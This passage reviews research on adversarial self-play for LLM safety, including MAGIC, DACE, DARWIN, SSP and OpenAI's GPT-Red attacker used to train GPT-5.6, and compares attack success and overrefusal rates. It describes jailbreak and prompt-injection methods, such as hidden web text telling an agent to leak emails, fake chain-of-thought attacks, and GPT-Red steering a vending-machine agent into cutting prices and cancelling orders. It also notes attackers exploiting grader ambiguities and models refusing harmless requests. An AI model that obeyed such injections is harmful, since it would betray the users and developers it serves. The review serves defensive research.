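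Both papers prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. The defender can always refuse and get a reward of at least zero, so no prompt can push its best reward below zero. Liu and colleagues prove this for the defender's average reward on each prompt, and Wen and colleagues prove it for every answer the defender might give. But a defender that refused everything would also be safe by this standard, and neither proof shows that training reaches an equilibrium.

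### Tests against static and frozen attackers

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone on a static set of attacks. They also tested both methods with extra training on ordinary conversations, to preserve the quality of the model's answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B. "Disguised" requests come from WildJailbreak, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

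| Training | ASR, disguised harmful requests | Refused, disguised harmless requests | Refused, XSTest | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 36.9% |
| Static attacks | 51.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 21.0% |
| Static attacks, with conversations | 50.5% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 37.2% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 38.1% |

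Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than static training because the model had to write new attacks. With ordinary conversations included, the two methods took about the same time, so the last two rows give the fairer comparison. In those rows, self-play lowered ASR by 13 points instead of 24.

Some of that gain may come from extra caution. Applying the d′ formula from the harmful-rate experiment to the disguised requests gives about 2.2 for both of the last two rows, so self-play did not clearly improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The estimate is rough because the harmless test has only 250 prompts and the two models differ on about five of them.

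Self-play also changes two things at once. Its attacks are new in every round, and they adapt to the defender. A frozen attacker, which writes new prompts but doesn't learn, separates the two. Wen and colleagues tested one on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Training | ASR, disguised harmful requests | Refused, disguised harmless requests | Refused, XSTest | d′, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 1.9 |
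| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 50.4% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 8.4% | 18.8% | 2.5 |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.7 |

The defender was safer when trained against a frozen attacker, but it refused fewer harmless requests when the attacker was learning too. This is consistent with the rewards, since a learning attacker can keep finding harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses. But the defender may also have become less strict because its attacker grew weaker, as later tests of MAGIC's attacker suggest.

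The model trained without an attacker refused half of the disguised harmless requests but almost none of the harmless requests in XSTest, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed these refusals.

### An attacker with a growing set of strategies

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison. It trains a guardrail, a separate classifier that decides whether to block a prompt before it reaches the chat model. The attacker learns by changing its collection of rewriting strategies rather than by updating its weights. The collection grows from 50 to 200 strategies as the attacker finds, combines and modifies them and discards those that work poorly on a test model. The attacker also uses the guardrail's decisions to choose which strategies to apply next.

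For each request, the attacker tries up to 20 disguises and stops at the first one that the guardrail misjudges. This is the "stop at first success" rule from the invented example, so DARWIN adapts attack strength to each prompt. Qi and colleagues did not compare this rule with a fixed number of attempts.

They compared ways of supplying attacks, giving each the same budget and number of examples. The second column gives the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail caught, averaged over nine benchmarks. The third gives the attack success rate (ASR) for kinds of attack they excluded from training.

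| Source of attacks | Harmful prompts caught | ASR, excluded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting guardrail) | 84.7% | – |
| Static data from the final attacker | 89.6% | – |
| Frozen attacker, 50 strategies | – | 49% |
| Frozen attacker, 100 strategies | 90.3% | – |
| Frozen attacker, 200 strategies | 92.5% | – |
| Growing collection, no feedback from the guardrail | 91.7% | 38% |
| Growing collection, with feedback | 95.0% | 26% |

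Static data produced nearly half of the total gain. Writing new attacks with the same 200 strategies added 2.9 points, and an attacker that both grew its collection of strategies and used feedback added another 2.5. Growing the collection without feedback did slightly worse than having all 200 strategies from the start. Like a ramped schedule, a growing collection begins with weaker attacks that take up part of the budget.

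The drop from 49% to 26% on excluded attacks overstates the benefit of adapting to the guardrail, because the frozen attacker had only 50 strategies. The drop from 38% to 26% better isolates the effect of the feedback. A frozen attacker with all 200 strategies would be a useful additional control.

The excluded attacks applied 30 strategies to 100 requests. Qi and colleagues chose strategies that differed in mechanism, not just wording. But they kept the prompts fixed, so the guardrail would probably fail more often against an attacker that could revise them.

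### Attackers that settle on a few strategies

An attacker can earn high rewards by repeating one trick that works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but under self-play, where the defender also learns, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A defender that learns will eventually resist a repeated trick, but that doesn't guarantee that the attacker will use a variety of tactics.

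Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, call this problem attack strategy collapse. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role play or technical language, which gives 120 cells. If p is the share of attacks in each cell and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacks are spread, an attacker has collapsed when

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}<\tau$$

The ratio is 1 when the attacks are spread equally across the cells and 0 when they are all in one cell. The threshold τ has to be chosen.

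DACE builds on MAGIC and adds a reward for using neglected cells. It keeps an archive A of successful attacks and rewards a new attack x by how much it would even out the archive, compared with the best possible addition:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_{A\cup\{x\}})-H(p_A)}{\max_b\big[H(p_{A\cup\{x_b\}})-H(p_A)\big]}\right)$$

x_b is an imagined attack in cell b. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the archive has three attacks in one cell and one in another. A new attack gets a reward of 1 in an empty cell, 0.29 in the cell with one attack, and 0 in the cell with three. Without the denominator, the reward would shrink towards zero as the archive grew. Failed attacks get half the reward of successful ones, so exploring still brings the attacker some reward.

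In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 106 of the 120 cells and MAGIC's used 55. When Yu and colleagues removed the diversity reward from DACE, coverage fell to 34.7%, or about 42 cells. But by their own definition of collapse, the two attackers barely differ, with ratios of 0.72 for DACE and 0.71 for MAGIC. DACE's attacker reached many more cells but used most of the extra ones rarely. The comparison may also be biased towards DACE, because its attacker declares which cell it is using, whereas Yu and colleagues had to label MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

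Tests on other models give stronger evidence that something went wrong with MAGIC's attacker. On four chat models that neither MAGIC's nor DACE's attacker had trained against, the average success rate of MAGIC's attacker fell from 43.9% halfway through training to 14.3% at the end, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. The average for DACE's attacker rose from 63.5% to 67.7% over the same period.

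### Defenders that forget earlier attacks

As the attacker moves on, the defender trains less on older attacks and may lose its resistance to them. Yu and colleagues call this defence adversarial forgetting and measure it with

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

The set H_{t₀} contains the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step t₀, and the defender has forgotten if F exceeds a chosen tolerance.

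This definition misses some forgetting. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds 60% of the time at first, 5% after the defender trains on them, and 30% later. The defender has lost much of what it learned, but F is still −30 points because it is the final rate minus the first. Comparing the final rate with the lowest rate reached in between would show the loss.

DACE counters forgetting by mixing 32 archived attacks into each defender batch of 64 new ones. For every archived attack it counts the replays on which the defender gave at least one harmful answer, s, and those on which it gave none, f. The estimated threat is

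$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack enters the archive with s = 1, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The estimate falls to 0.50 after one replay without a harmful answer and to 0.40 after two, at which point the attack leaves the archive. All counts shrink by 10% each round, so older results have less influence. To choose attacks for replay, DACE draws a random value from the probability distribution around each estimate and replays the 32 attacks with the highest values. This gives attacks with few replays a chance of being tested again.

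Without the archive replay, attacks saved early in training succeeded 3.4 times as often against the final defender, although the attacker still covered 99.1% of the grid. Without the diversity reward, coverage collapsed but resistance to saved attacks stayed close to that of the full system. The two problems therefore seem to need separate remedies. Replay also requires the defender to generate 50% more answers during its turn, which increases the whole system's computation on answers by about 25% per round.

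### A simpler replay rule

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, had already used replay in a system that they published in January 2026. Their Safety Self-Play (SSP) uses one model for both roles and keeps two pools, one of requests on which the attacker failed and one of jailbreaks that fooled the defender. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), which SSP converts into rewards between 0 and 1. The priority of item i for replay is

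$$(1-\bar r_i)+\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where r̄ is its latest reward, n is the number of times SSP has replayed it, and N is the size of the pool. The first term favours hard items and the second favours items with few replays.

The second term initially matters more. The pools levelled off at about 80 items, which makes the second term 2.96 for an item that SSP has never replayed and 2.09 after one replay. The first term can differ by at most 0.5 between items, because an item leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5. SSP therefore picks every new item before any item it has already replayed, however hard the replayed one is.

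SSP also keeps only the latest reward, as Yu and colleagues point out, so one lucky refusal can remove a dangerous attack. If SSP samples one answer, a jailbreak that works on 30% of tries has a 70% chance of leaving the pool on its first replay. DACE samples four answers per replay and would remove the same attack after two replays only about 6% of the time. Yu and colleagues did not run SSP on their tests, so it's unclear how much this difference matters in training.

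Wang and colleagues removed parts of SSP one at a time. The table shows the average of their reported ASRs over six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and TAP.

| System | Qwen2.5 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacker and defender | 6.2% | 11.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% |
| No replay | 5.1% | 9.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Replay at random | 4.2% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Full system | 2.0% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |

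Random replay lowered ASR by about a point or less, and the priority rule lowered it by another two points on three models. On Mistral, the rule made almost no difference on average, and random replay was slightly better against GCG, PAIR and TAP. Using separate models made SSP worse, which contradicts Wen and colleagues' reason for separating them. MAGIC did better than Self-RedTeam in Wen and colleagues' tests, but the two systems also use different safety classifiers and initialize the attacker differently.

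Wang and colleagues also report that both roles' rewards rose over time with replay, but moved in opposite directions around 0.5 without it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two rewards for any single exchange always add up to 1. They can rise together only if they come partly from different exchanges, such as replayed ones.

### When one side always wins

MAGIC and DACE learn by comparing several answers to the same prompt. For a group of answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, each answer's influence on the update is proportional to its advantage:

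$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the defender gives four answers to a harmful prompt, three refusals that each earn a reward of +2 and one harmful answer that earns −2. Each refusal has an advantage of +0.58 and the harmful answer has −1.73, so the update makes refusing more likely. If the attack fails every time or works every time, all four answers earn the same reward, so every difference from the mean is zero and the defender learns nothing from the prompt.

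If the defender answers harmfully with probability q and otherwise refuses, a group of four responses contains both outcomes with probability 1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴. This probability is 88% when q is 0.5, 34% when it is 0.1, and 4% when it is 0.01. The method therefore learns mostly from prompts of medium difficulty, so a frozen attacker can run out of useful ones. Liu and colleagues found that a defender trained on static attacks soon handled nearly all of them safely but remained vulnerable to attacks outside the training set.

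The attacker has the same problem when the defender becomes too strong. Against defenders from the same stage of training, DACE's attacker succeeded only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. At 3%, about 89% of groups of four attacks would contain no success. The diversity reward still differs between failed attacks in different cells, so the attacker can keep learning. MAGIC's attacker has no such reward, which may be one reason it got worse. SSP's five-point scale also helps, because an attack gets some credit for a partly harmful answer.

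For each role, Self-RedTeam compares rewards across the whole batch instead of within each prompt. If every answer to a prompt fails, the prompt still produces an update, but the update only makes those answers less likely, because there is no better answer to the same prompt to learn from. Yu and colleagues warn that this approach would work poorly with replay. Archived attacks are harder than average, so even the best answers to them could be treated as below average.

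### Safety and overrefusal across the systems

Wen and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam alongside MAGIC, and Yu and colleagues followed the same procedure for DACE. The table omits Self-RedTeam's Llama results, which came from a different judge.

| Model | Training | ASR, disguised harmful requests | ASR, PAIR | Refused, disguised harmless requests | Refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 70.1% | 44.4% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
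| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 31.9% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 25.3% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| | DACE | 6.8% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 58.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 40.2% | 25.3% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| | MAGIC | 7.6% | 21.9% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| | DACE | 7.5% | 12.5% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.9% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| | MAGIC | 14.7% | 20.9% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
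| | DACE | 11.8% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% |

These models became much safer with only small changes in overrefusal. On Qwen2.5 7B, d′ for the disguised requests rose from 1.9 to 2.7 with MAGIC and to 4.0 with DACE. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on the hardest half of a fixed set of prompts had lowered d′, even when they mixed in look-alikes.

The PAIR results are a better test of safety than the disguised requests, which come from the same dataset as the training requests. The classifier that scored the disguised requests also supplied the rewards for MAGIC and DACE, whereas GPT-4o judged the PAIR results. DACE still did better than MAGIC against PAIR on all three models, but this advantage comes from single training runs, and DACE's defender trained on more answers per round.

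Models trained with self-play can still refuse many harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues applied Self-RedTeam to a Llama model without its built-in refusals, the model's refusal rate on disguised harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 19.4%. On the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the full method led to refusals of 6.4% of these requests, compared with 47% for a version of the method without the private reasoning step. Latent adversarial training did far worse on the ordinary model, which then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's safe questions.

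SSP trains only on harmful requests and has no reward for answering harmless ones. It refused 24% to 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, fewer than the four other defences in the comparison, which refused 28% to 36%. Wang and colleagues do not give a rate for the undefended models, so it is unclear whether SSP increased overrefusal.

DARWIN relies most heavily on harmless data. Of the 500 examples in each of its 20 rounds, 450 are harmless, and half of those carry the same disguises as the attacks. The final guardrail blocked 2.4% of XSTest's safe questions and 20% of a harder set of harmless requests from JailbreakBench. The rate on the harder set rose to 41% when Qi and colleagues left the harmless examples undisguised, and to 75% when they removed them. Both changes also made the guardrail catch more harmful prompts, so the harmless data made it less strict as well as more accurate.

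None of these defences holds up well against an attacker that can keep trying. In the X-Teaming test, the attacker tries up to ten plans for a multi-turn conversation on each request, and succeeds if any of them works. It succeeded on 94.9% of requests to the original Qwen2.5 7B, 89.9% to Self-RedTeam, 85.4% to MAGIC and 79.1% to DACE. Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker against three published MAGIC models, allowing up to 60 tries per request. It succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests, after an average of 3 to 12 tries.

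## OpenAI's GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

The defenders in MAGIC and DACE trained against attackers that got one try at each request, and these defenders failed against attackers that could keep trying. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that practises on the defender before submitting each attack. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three production models (Sol, Terra and Luna). GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, making it the largest published safety run of its kind.

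GPT-Red sets how long it works on each attack, and OpenAI selected the attacks for training GPT-5.6 based on how often each one succeeded.

### Prompt injection

GPT-Red mainly targets prompt injection rather than requests for harmful content. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies instructions that conflict with what the user or developer wants. Nolan (2025) gives the example of hidden text on a web page that tells an AI agent to share the user's emails. This is an indirect injection because the instruction arrives in material the agent reads during a task, such as a search result, an email or a file. In a direct injection, the user types the conflicting instruction, for instance to make a chatbot reveal a PIN its developer told it to keep secret.

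OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and tool outputs. Both kinds of injection are attempts to make a lower-ranked source override a higher one.

In an indirect injection attack, the user's own request is usually legitimate, so the model has to ignore the planted instruction and finish the task. Refusing everything is therefore a poor defence. GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less practice with them.

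### Practising on the defender

Each round of GPT-Red's training works as follows:

1. Draw a task, such as answering a question from the web, and choose one of several defender models.
2. Choose where the attack will go, such as one search result, and what it should make the defender do, such as upload private data.
3. Let GPT-Red write draft attacks, test them on the defender and revise them.
4. Discard the test runs and check whether the attack that GPT-Red submits is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
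5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue the task from that point.
6. Reward GPT-Red if the attack achieved its goal, and reward the defender for resisting it and completing the user's task. Then update both.

For step 3, GPT-Red has a tool that runs the defender on a draft and returns what the defender did, often with its token probabilities and feedback from a judge model. GPT-Red can also write code to test many variations at once. In one case, it practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then made the real agent cut an item's price to 50 cents, offer a new item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

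Wallace and colleagues measured how much a frozen attacker gains from practice against a defender. With the same number of calls to the defender, the attacker either made independent attempts or saw the result of each attempt before making the next. It succeeded on more tasks when it saw the results, and the advantage grew with the number of calls.

GPT-Red submits an attack when it rates it good enough or runs out of time, so the number of calls depends partly on how well the defender resists. This resembles the "stop at first success" rule, except that GPT-Red can keep testing an attack that has already worked. Stopping at the first success would keep some attacks that had worked only by luck. In one published example, GPT-Red ran five drafts five times each before choosing one.

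An attack is invalid if it uses powers that a real attacker wouldn't have. GPT-Red may edit one tool response or a few unprotected files, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. Some environments also limit the attack's length or format. Without these rules, GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing parts of the task that no outsider could reach.

The checks miss some false successes. In one environment, a system message banned emojis and symbols, and a simple request to reply in Chinese made the automatic grader record a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguities. A defender trained on many of these cases might learn to refuse harmless requests.

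### Several defenders at once

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. DACE counters this by rewarding variety directly. GPT-Red instead trains against many defenders with different weaknesses, so no single strategy works on all of them.

An experiment with nine frozen defenders supports this. Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to the original defender. But the experiment did not include a comparable attacker trained on a single defender, and Wallace and colleagues describe the collapse in their preliminary runs but do not measure it.

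Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helps. Attackers trained against fixed defenders did well against those defenders but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat attacks. Under self-play, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker did not seem to forget what it had learned.

### Frozen attackers and an attacker that learns

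Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller controlled comparison on direct injections. They trained a small model from the GPT-5 series against three kinds of attacker:

- A frozen attacker that wrote attacks without testing them
- A frozen attacker that could test and revise its attacks on the defender
- An attacker that learned alongside the defender through self-play

The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker tried simple overrides of the system message early on and more elaborate attacks later.

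Wallace and colleagues plot these results without stating the final scores. They also don't discuss the difference between the two frozen attackers. Since neither of those attackers learns, comparing them would best show the value of adapting each attack to the defender. The researchers report no overrefusal rates for the three arms and don't say whether the arms used equal computation. Testing drafts and updating the attacker both take extra computation, so the learning attacker may have used the most.

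The learning attacker also became more skilled during training. Its advantage could come from that skill or from adapting to the defender's weaknesses as they changed. Wallace and colleagues could separate the two by freezing the attacker after self-play and training a new defender against it.

Training made GPT-Red a better attacker than GPT-5.5, the model it started from. Wallace and colleagues had both models try to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones.

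### Training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half

OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-Red* (2026), says that GPT-Red had finished its own training before it produced attacks for GPT-5.6. It was therefore a frozen attacker, though a much stronger one than those in the controlled comparison. That comparison favours a learning attacker, so it doesn't directly support OpenAI's method for GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues split a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, which they measured as each attack's average success rate over several attempts on a defender model. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and they kept the stronger half for testing. This per-example selection rule does the opposite of Gupta and colleagues' hardest-half rule, but its purpose was to create a difficult test, not to find the best training data.

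They also held out of training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs software. Over the course of training, GPT-5.6's robustness, the share of attacks it resists, rose above 50% on the held-out attacks and datasets, and reached 89% on one of them. Grading mistakes and ambiguous tasks sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

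Training on weaker attacks therefore also helped GPT-5.6 resist stronger ones. Because one attacker wrote both halves, the strong attacks may use many of the same strategies as the weak ones, but more skilfully. The ranking also depends on which model Wallace and colleagues used to score the attacks, and the paper does not name it. The experiment with nine defenders suggests that an attack that worked well on that model could be weak against GPT-5.6.

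The result can't show whether weaker attacks are better or worse training data than stronger ones, because no version of GPT-5.6 was trained on the stronger half. Hu and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that stronger attacks might have worked better, while Bao and colleagues' results with altered images suggest that the very strongest might have worked worse. A fair test would set aside some of the strongest attacks, then train copies of the same model on equal numbers of weak, random and strong attacks from the rest, and measure robustness and performance on ordinary tasks.

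### Direct injections and earlier progress

The largest reported gain is on "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning so that it treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this kind of attack, so GPT-5.6 was probably trained on similar ones.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy, but not on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The two models are several releases apart, so other improvements could account for part of the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for the release, shows how robustness to known indirect injections changed across these releases. "Connectors" are links to services such as email, and the second test uses stronger attacks.

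| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Most of the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. According to the paper, OpenAI began training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, but according to the blog post, it began with GPT-5.3. If the blog post is right, most of the improvement on connectors had nothing to do with GPT-Red. The stronger test shows a large later gain, from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for Sol.

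### The held-out injection exercise

Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-Red against each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in new scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The attack success rate (ASR) fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. For direct injections, Sol's rate was about 0.05%.

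These rates count individual attempts, including drafts. As The Decoder points out, an attacker who can try repeatedly will do better. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 44%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the risk would be lower if the successes came from just a few scenarios. The rates also aren't comparable with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.1, which measure the share of scenarios in which attackers found a working attack (84% for GPT-Red and 13% for humans).

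The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but the attacks came from the same attacker that had supplied its training data. Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker against each defended model, but Wallace and colleagues report no such test for GPT-5.6. They did replay the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, and none truly succeeded. This is a fairly weak test, because those attacks were written against older models.

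Newer attacks from outside OpenAI were more successful. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, tested Sol on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an estimated ASR of 27.0% when the attacker gets 15 attempts at each scenario. This is the best available test of GPT-5.6 against attacks that GPT-Red didn't write, and it shows that substantial weaknesses remained. It doesn't show how much GPT-Red's attacks helped, because it includes no comparison with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without them.

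### Jailbreaks and overrefusal

GPT-5.6's improvement did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. When OpenAI tested the models with attackers that adapt over several turns, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The company treats these results as provisional because it is still revising the test. The attacks GPT-Red supplied for GPT-5.6 were prompt injections, so the results fit the earlier evidence that adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack it includes.

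OpenAI has not published an overrefusal rate that would show whether this training makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues say they measure overrefusal but give no figures. In the blog post, OpenAI says that it designed tests for overrefusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no figures there either. The system card's tests of disallowed content measure unsafe answers, not unnecessary refusals.

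Standard tests such as XSTest would also miss a problem specific to prompt injection. A model that has learned to distrust files and web pages might ignore instructions it should follow, such as when the user asks it to carry out the set-up steps in a file. Rewarding the defender for completing its task discourages this only if some training tasks depend on such instructions. A useful test would mix legitimate and planted instructions in the same kinds of file and measure how often the model follows each.

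### GPT-6 Astra and other laboratories

OpenAI continued to use GPT-Red's approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Robustness to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, and robustness to its direct injections reached 99.99%. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate with 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, though that test used a version of Astra with extra safeguards switched on.

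Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors, including jailbreaks from attackers that OpenAI had not used in training. A chart in OpenAI's system card shows that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones, so injection resistance can improve without increasing overrefusal overall. But OpenAI also changed other parts of Astra's training, so GPT-Red's contribution to either improvement can't be determined from these results.

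The gains may be smaller for OpenAI's cheaper models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness to indirect injection of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, but takes these figures from another blog's analysis of OpenAI's report.

Other laboratories also train against injections. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude and earlier work on Google's Gemini. They say that previous automated attackers either did no learning or trained on narrow goals in few environments. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a page from the German consultancy ctsd, lists a success rate for indirect injections of 4.8% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% against Astra. If both figures come from the same test, Anthropic's model resisted injections better than one trained with GPT-Red's approach. The page doesn't explain how Anthropic trained its model,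 so the comparison is weak evidence about which training method works best.
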